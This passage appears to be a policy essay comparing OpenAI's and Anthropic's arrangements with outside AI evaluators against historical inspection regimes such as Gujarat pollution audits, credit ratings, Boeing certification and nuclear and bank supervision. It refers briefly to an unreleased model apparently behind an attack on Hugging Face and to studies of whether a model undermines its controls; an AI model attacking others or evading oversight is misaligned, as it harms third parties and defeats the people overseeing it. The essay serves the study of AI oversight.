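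Each agreement starts from a scope that OpenAI has accepted. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a second study, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

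By 4 December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had announced that it would also examine tests and internal use. If OpenAI insists on the narrower scope, Apollo could determine whether that part of training encouraged a model to undermine its controls, but probably not whether models do so when OpenAI's staff use them.

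Each member of Transluce's team also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable for people who will handle valuable secrets. Reuters reported in October that AI companies were worried about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. But a company that can reject individual evaluators could turn away one it expects to be difficult and cite confidentiality as the reason.

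The interview rules are a bigger problem. Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI has authorised and can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An engineer who wanted to say privately that her manager had ignored a warning would lose her anonymity before she could explain the warning.

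Suppose, to invent an example, that an authorised employee tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off for a week. The evaluator cannot publish this on the employee's word alone. She can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming it, or confirm it independently from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, she may say so and explain how the refusal limits her conclusions. The rule is meant to avoid publishing one employee's mistake, which would be unfair to the company. But it works badly if the logs for that week fall outside the agreed scope, because OpenAI would then control both ways of confirming the story.

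OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's two planned reports, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right and will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. These rights to describe the limits improve on the 2025 contracts and give OpenAI more reason to grant reasonable requests, although an evaluator may struggle to describe what a missing document would have shown.

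The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will study at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones. An unreleased model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Under the same rule, an evaluator who had discovered that model's tendencies a month before the attack could not have told the public about them.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is separate from the company's managers. Disputes go first to OpenAI's contact person, then to executives and the committee, but Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Evaluators can therefore bypass an obstructive manager and reach the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. However, the arrangement gives no one outside the OpenAI group the power to order the company to hand over a document.

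Money is less of a problem for Transluce, which accepts no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire can evidently refuse OpenAI, but a company that might sell itself to the firm it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it seems better to count that work as technical help than as inspection.

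### Altman's pledge and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR report that Boise State Public Radio republished. She argued that employees matter because they point out what an evaluator has overlooked. Messages matter for a similar reason, since an evaluator who doesn't know that two teams disagreed about an alarm won't think to ask for records of the disagreement.

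Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and has given each of them different terms. thezvi is more positive about the voluntary pilots and calls the partners credible. His main complaint about their content is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems the most serious gap, because almost everything in the agreements concerns how models behave, whereas the July failure was largely about what people did with information they already had.

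OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This may all be true, and starting with a pilot is reasonable. But Altman did not describe a pilot in September, and Anthropic had already given METR broader access when OpenAI announced its terms.

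In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers with the most direct experience of its dealings with evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that all three were closely involved with that investigation, and that the ostensible reason for firing them was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside collaboration on safety. By 12 October, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, had said in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-regulation.

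It isn't clear whether OpenAI dismissed the employees for helping evaluators or for breaking a rule that any company would enforce. A developer that admits outsiders has to decide what staff may tell them, and thezvi does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified. Still, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking. Someone who isn't sure what they may share will probably share less than the rules allow, particularly when the people who had worked most closely with outsiders have just lost their jobs.

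Korbak believes OpenAI is quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in his last week, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer. Both men have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their point about access.

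### Anthropic and the other developers

Developers had been sharing internal information with METR for some months before the September pledges. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals, regardless of product launches. It wrote a private report for each company and a single public one. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

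Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have since signed the White House Accord, which does not require them to go further than this. Anthropic has gone further, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. OpenAI's approved lists work in almost the opposite way.

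Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which it takes to include holding no shares in the company they evaluate. It sorts them into three tiers with different degrees of freedom. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. It can report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, so its remit includes the company's conduct, which METR had agreed not to cover at OpenAI.

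Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against the arrangement. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, he says, while six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of their time keeping up. METR and Redwood's trouble with the Hugging Face messages suggests that he is right. The arrangements also differ legally, because bank examiners do not depend on the bank's invitation.

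METR published its first high-access report on Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far Anthropic's own AI is speeding up its research. This is a question on which outsiders have almost nothing to go on except what the company tells them, and few official bodies could have answered it so fast. (METR had a head start, having reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.)

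METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In October the permitted redactions had sounded narrow, covering things like customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

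Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, since publishing how to speed up AI research could make the race between developers worse. METR was also able to disclose that the redactions had happened and to list, in general terms, the important evidence it could not discuss. The missing evidence is still a serious loss because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret it, and much of it had several plausible readings. Other experts might have drawn a different conclusion, but they cannot see the evidence.

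## What happens when firms choose and pay their own inspectors?

Evaluators have worked inside AI developers for only a few months, too little time to tell whether depending on a developer biases their reports. Other industries have used private inspectors for decades, and the inspected firm usually chooses and pays them. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from factories in western India.

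### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state, began requiring yearly environmental audits from the plants most likely to pollute. Most plants hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. They could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

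Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000, so auditors must often have skipped the measurements. The regulator reviewed most reports only as a formality.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test new rules, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to the new rules, and the rest stayed under the old ones.

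| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, and as little as 35,000 for the rest |

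Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-measured pollution at a sample of the ordinary plants and compared the results with the auditors' reports. For soot and similar particles, auditors reported 7% of the ordinary plants above the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Of the auditors' figures, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. They presumably clustered there because an auditor who invents a figure wants one that passes without looking too good.

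Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the ordinary system were false passes, meaning that the auditor reported a legal level and the re-check found an illegal one. The new rules made a false pass about 80% less likely. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal level when the new rules applied. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' soot readings still falling just below the limit, against 14% of the re-checks.

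About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). J-PAL, the research centre to which the economists belong, describes this in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, although the trial found a clear effect only for water. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

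The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They probably cleaned up because an honest report was likely to lead to severe penalties or threats. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over it.

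Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If auditors are re-checked but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment without a fixed fee might leave auditors too poorly paid to take the measurements. The only hint about a single part's effect comes from the accuracy bonus, which began a year after the others. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at that point by about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, nobody randomised the timing, and something else could have changed that year. The trial is good evidence that the old arrangement as a whole corrupted the audits, but it doesn't prove that payment alone did, or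 that random assignment alone would fix the problem.

An unsigned blog post, *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), objects that the re-checks relied on committed research staff and would demand too much of a weak public body. Gujarat had adopted some of the reform two years earlier. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants across the state at random, leaving no discretion to auditors or officials, and the plants again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. This suggests that the regulator was more worried about who chooses the auditor and sets the price than about who pays. The objection may still be right about the re-checks, since J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme doesn't mention them or give any results.

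### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to judge how likely the securities were to be repaid. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* reports that when someone at an agency thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the highest rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost business at once, while the penalty for a bad rating was years away and never large enough to threaten the agency's survival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

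Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money influenced the agencies' ratings, even if the agencies also made the same mistake about house prices as almost everyone else. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged a type of bundled debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment, but Griffin and Tang's result is hard to explain if the agency knew no better.

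Competition between the agencies made things worse, and many proposals for licensed AI verifiers depend on competition. Supporters of these proposals argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than officials are, and that competing for customers will keep the verifiers' standards up to date. That should work if the customers want strict verifiers. Scholl points out that people buying a building usually do want strict fire inspection, because they could be inside during a fire. But some buyers of AI might take light verification as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

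AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that under the main American proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot scheme in which a certificate would help a developer defend itself in court. This would give developers a reason to shop around for a certificate, much as issuers of securities did for AAA ratings.

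### Boeing employees who certified for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays and manages them. From 2009, Boeing also selected them, under FAA oversight. Boeing's certification staff helped certify the 737 MAX, an airliner with new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. MCAS played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

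In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, flight-control software for the 737 MAX, activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the US House transport committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the agency, according to its final report of September 2020. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

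The FAA was at fault as well as Boeing's representatives. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. The House committee described FAA managers who had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, so government employment did not guarantee firmness either. Flying also became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could represent it and prohibited managers from interfering, but left delegation in place, evidently because it thought the practice worth keeping.

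The closest equivalent to Boeing's representatives at an AI company is its internal safety team, when officials rely on what that team writes. California relies on such writing when it receives developers' summaries of their own risk assessments. Embedded evaluators have an advantage over Boeing's representatives because another organisation employs them and can protect their careers. But the representatives already worked with the people who had run the simulator test, while an evaluator who may interview only approved staff might never hear of a similar test.

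### Company auditors after Enron

Public companies hire accounting firms to check their accounts. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25m for the audit and $27m for other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after revelations that it had hidden large debts and losses. Andersen's clients left and the firm broke up.

Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms since Andersen's collapse, because so few are left. Other auditors therefore have less reason to be strict for fear of the same fate. He contrasts Andersen's fate with the $745,000 fine for accountants to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. A company's shareholders and lenders can lose far more than that if the accounts are wrong.

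Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying their own auditors. The act restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the same client and put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Instead, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision that inspects accounting firms and can investigate and fine them. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and securities dealers, so an accounting firm cannot punish the board by taking its business elsewhere.

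Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect accounting firms in their countries, even firms that audited companies listed in the United States, and this allowed researchers to study the board's effect. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares firms that the board could inspect with firms that it could not, and finds that the first group did better audits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States and so were outside the board's responsibility. Their audits also improved after the board first inspected their auditors, by more than the threat of inspection alone would explain. Auditors who changed their methods for the inspector seem to have used the new methods for their other clients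 too.

Investors appear to value the inspections too. *Audit regulation and cost of equity capital* compares companies using the different dates on which foreign governments began letting the board inspect auditors. Shareholders accepted a lower return from companies whose auditors the board could inspect, so those companies could raise money more cheaply. The benefit was smaller for companies that were already well governed, which is consistent with inspection partly making up for weak governance.

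These three studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. A government that admits foreign inspectors may be tightening its own rules at the same time, and researchers have to judge audit quality from indirect signs, such as how readily the auditor warns that a client may fail. Still, the studies use different companies and measures and their findings agree, so inspecting auditors probably helps. They don't show how much bias remains, because none compares these auditors with auditors whom the client doesn't choose and pay.

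Part of the benefit may come from helping conscientious clients choose an auditor. In 2025 the board interviewed more than 250 chairs of the committees that hire auditors. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, the chairs found it useful to compare the faults recorded for each firm in the board's inspection reports. Such comparisons do little to stop a client who prefers a careless auditor from hiring one.

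Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports that the six largest firms did better in their latest inspections. Fewer recorded faults could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors. Better audits seem the likelier explanation here, since much of the inspecting probably took place before the board's leadership changed early in 2026, but it will be harder to tell in future. In January the SEC (2026) cut the board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1m. A week later the SEC (2026) announced the appointment of a new chairman who had spent forty years at EY, one of the firms the board inspects. He supports reassessing the inspection programme, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). He may know from experience exactly where audits go wrong, and a reassessment could improve inspections.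 But the example shows that a second layer of inspectors also needs protection from the industry, and from a government that wants to spend less on it.

Secrecy also weakens the board, which by law must keep an investigation confidential until it reaches a settlement or final decision. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant said in March that accounting firms drag cases out because of this rule, so the public learns of them only years later. An AI inspector under a similar rule might not disclose a fault until long after the developer had replaced the model.

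### Ships and boilers

Private inspectors have done better in some industries, including shipping, where the inspected firm pays. Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, began in 1760 because insurers wanted to know which ships were sound. Shipowners now choose and pay their society, yet insurers rely on its certificates and many governments delegate their own safety inspections to it.

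A careless classification society is more likely to face consequences than a careless auditor in Gujarat was. Officials in foreign ports board ships and detain the dangerous ones, and the European and Canadian authorities publish how well each society's ships perform. A government can stop recognising a society with a bad record. These checks are far from perfect. The tanker *Erika* had a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA when it broke in two off Brittany in 1999, and French courts later convicted RINA over the oil spill. Owners have also switched societies to avoid expensive repairs, so the leading societies agreed rules to discourage it.

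Insurers that inspect boilers lose money when their inspectors miss a defect that causes an explosion. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than a thousand people. It inspected the boilers it insured and paid out if one exploded. Many American states now accept insurers' inspections in place of their own. Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following century, although better steel, engineering codes and state laws account for much of the decline.

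In both industries, somebody who would lose money in an accident uses the inspector's findings, and accidents are common enough to reveal careless inspectors. Port officials also provide something like Gujarat's re-checks. AI Frontiers' article proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. But large AI accidents are so rare that an insurer could inspect badly for years without anyone noticing.

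### Evaluators that refuse fees

The AI evaluators with the closest access to developers are funded differently from all these inspectors. METR and Transluce take no fee from the developers they assess, so a developer that dislikes their findings cannot cut their pay. Much of the money in the field comes from philanthropists. In Gujarat, though, the plants lost control of both the auditor's fee and the choice of auditor, while philanthropic funding removes only the developer's control of the fee. OpenAI still chose its evaluators and decided what they could examine.

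Donors can also create conflicts of interest. If some of the wealth that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away reaches organisations that evaluate AI, those evaluators' income could depend on the share price of a company they inspect. An evaluator could refuse such gifts or insist that the donor sell the shares first, but it might then have less funding.

On the other hand, today's evaluators have less reason to be lenient than the rating agencies did, because they don't sell certification. No developer needs METR's approval to release a model or win a lawsuit. A law that made a verifier's certificate valuable would change this, and would probably attract new verifiers that do charge fees. The good behaviour of a few nonprofits in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how commercial verifiers would behave.

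An inspection can also go wrong without any dishonesty if its budget is too small. The Gujarat auditors were paid less than the measurements cost. METR and Redwood had a similar problem with the Hugging Face messages, but they were short of time. Even generous donors cannot get the evaluators more days inside OpenAI.

The Gujarat reform's re-checks would be easier to apply to tests of AI models than to judgements about managers. A second team could repeat an evaluator's tests if the developer kept a copy of the same model and gave both teams the same access. It could also check repairs, such as those OpenAI says it made to its monitoring system. But two careful inspectors could read the same messages between managers and disagree about who was at fault.

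Random assignment would be awkward in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers and not many evaluators able to assess them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an inspector needs time to learn a client's business, which is surely true of AI. Scholl argues that random assignment also removes the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. Gujarat's accuracy bonus partly addresses this, because more accurate auditors earned more even though plants couldn't choose them. But the researchers could calculate that bonus only because they had a second measurement to treat as correct, and nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether a model is inclined to deceive its developer.

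Honest reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution when accurate figures began to reach a regulator that could cut off their electricity. METR's reports go to the developer and the public, and no official has a duty to respond to them.

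## How well do government inspectors perform?

Government inspectors can usually make a firm respond to what they find, which embedded evaluators such as METR cannot do. This power is useful only if it makes firms safer, and researchers have tested that most carefully in ordinary workplaces, where accidents are common enough to measure.

### Random inspections of workplaces

The effect of workplace inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where somebody has just been hurt. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so inspectors may seem to have caused an improvement that would have happened without them. From 1996 to 2006, however, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, chose some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries at random.

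Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by using the random visits. They matched 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected firms in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size when several qualified. All the firms had a single site, and they averaged 34 employees. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that firms keep for inspectors. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can go up even when the workplace has become safer.

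Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% compared with the matched firms, and the cost of those injuries fell by 26%. The plausible range is about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, said the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business, although their sales estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%.

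A Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as only moderate, and Levine's comparison of the study to a clinical trial is a little generous. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they built the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip randomly selected firms. Still, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, and the reviewers were confident that inspections explained at least part of the difference.

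The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to choose which of 13,251 hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that injuries causing time off work fell by 4% at the workplaces inspectors visited, at a cost of about $3,400 per inspection. The 4% fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, give a larger estimate for the same programme, 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the gap may arise because inspectors eventually visited about a quarter of the comparison group, the workplaces the lottery had not selected, and the lower estimate does not adjust for this. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that the agency could have prevented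 up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

These inspectors did some good at modest cost, whereas Gujarat's private auditors mostly recorded false numbers. But neither study compares public and private inspectors of the same firms. Workplace inspectors also have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because they know how to recognize a missing machine guard and what to do about it.

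### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power, keeps inspectors at the plants permanently, whereas workplace inspectors leave at the end of each visit. It started the programme in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC says that by December 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at every plant.

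According to an NRC booklet, an inspector typically goes to the control room in the morning, where the operators tell her the state of the plant, and then attends the managers' daily planning meeting. Later she may read the operators' logbooks, watch a repair or a test of emergency equipment, or check that the company has fixed faults it recorded earlier. Some inspections take place at night or at weekends. Employees can also bring safety allegations directly to her, which is harder to do with Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI.

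If the inspector finds something important, she tells the plant's operators and her own managers. The NRC grades findings in four colours, from green to red, mostly by how much they raise the risk of an accident. A worse colour brings more inspections. The agency can also fine the operator or order the reactor to shut down, but the resident inspector can't do either on her own authority. Her findings go into public quarterly reports, as the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* explains.

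Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC tries to stop them from becoming too friendly with the people they inspect. It discourages them from socializing with plant employees, makes them disclose existing relationships and moves them after at most seven years, up from five previously. NRC staff had to weigh objectivity against knowledge of the site at a time when inspectors were becoming less experienced and leaving faster than the agency could train replacements (NRC 1997).

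### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, never designed to hold the pressure, still kept the cooling water in. The corrosion had gone on for years, with resident inspectors at the plant throughout.

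A 2004 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the inspectors had known about boric acid on the lid and air filters that kept clogging with it. They did not realise that these could signal a serious problem, so they did not fully pass on what they saw to NRC colleagues who might have recognised it. The NRC also regarded the company as a good performer, which made a closer look seem less urgent. OpenAI's staff similarly failed to pass on a warning before the July attack. Permanent access did not prevent such failures at Davis-Besse, and it might not prevent them at an AI company.

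The NRC had a second chance in 2001, after similar nozzles cracked at other plants. Its staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year and drafted an order requiring it. The company objected, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's own inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made that decision in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded proof of danger, when the legal test was only whether it had reasonable assurance of safety.

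The company deserves much of the blame, because it gave the NRC misleading information about how well it had inspected and cleaned the lid. It later paid $28m to avoid prosecution. But detecting misleading information is one of an inspector's main jobs. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and nobody was hurt.

In March 2026 the NRC voted to inspect less. The vote and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The programme began in 2000 with about 2,165 hours per site each year, according to a commissioner's voting record. Every plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but some of the saving comes from making their work more targeted.

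The NRC argues that plants have improved and that inspections of emergency planning, radiation protection and security now find very little. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, quotes an NRC employee who doesn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident but thinks inspectors will miss things. Few findings could mean that a plant is safe, that regular inspection keeps it safe, or that the inspectors are overlooking something. Nobody can tell which from the findings alone, because a plant with problems can still look fine in its records, as Davis-Besse did.

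The NRC is also losing experienced people. A commissioner told senators in May that 510 employees had left in 16 months and that the agency had hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

### Examiners at the largest banks

Banks are a closer comparison for AI companies than reactors are, because much of what can go wrong is in documents, computer models and managers' decisions. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that supervises most of the largest financial companies, does this work. It assigns each company its own team, which in 2014 had between eight and 21 people (12 on average), plus about nine specialists in particular risks.

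The team can ask for any report the bank produces, and it receives many daily or weekly. Examiners can't read everything, so they mostly look for changes. Reports written for senior managers and directors are especially useful because they show what decision-makers knew. Examiners also meet managers at every level and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same thing, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

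If something looks wrong, the team can investigate it informally or open a formal examination, which has a written scope, a closing meeting and a report. Examiners often prefer the informal route because it is quicker. The bank never sees the examiners' plan for the year, which makes it harder to prepare only the parts they will inspect. In about half of their work, examiners compare several firms on the same issue, so they can tell when one bank's practices are unusually weak.

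The teams had offices inside the banks until a few years before 2017. The New York Fed then started moving them back to its own building, partly because examiners could now reach the banks' systems remotely and partly to keep the teams independent. Team members could stay with one bank for at most five years, and the senior officers assigned to the largest firms had stayed only 2.3 years on average.

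Findings become demands of increasing severity. A supervisor can start at any level.

| Demand | What the bank must do | Number issued, January 2011 to November 2014 | Normally public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Fix a problem within a reasonable time | About 1,340 | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Start fixing a more serious or repeated problem at once | About 160 | No |
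| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | Fix a more serious set of failings, often under restrictions in the meantime | About 20 | No |
| Formal action | Obey a legally binding agreement or order, or pay a fine | About 20 | Yes |

Nearly all the demands are therefore confidential. A bank that ignores one risks harsher demands, the most severe being limits on its growth or orders to sell assets. The process is slow, and banks took on average 1.4 years to settle an ordinary matter and a year to settle one requiring immediate attention. Some of that time is sensibly spent checking that a repair will last. But at OpenAI, only two months passed between the agents' first note and the attack on Hugging Face.

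Eisenbach and colleagues, who worked for the New York Fed, describe this system but don't test whether it works. Three of them, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, later tested it in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). They noticed that the biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention from supervisors than similar banks in districts with larger neighbours. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and steadier results, and they grew just as fast and earned just as much. The extra attention wasn't randomly assigned, and the researchers were studying the kind of work their own employer does. The result is still encouraging, because it concerns continuous supervision of complicated firms.

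### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Frightened customers withdrew $42bn on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

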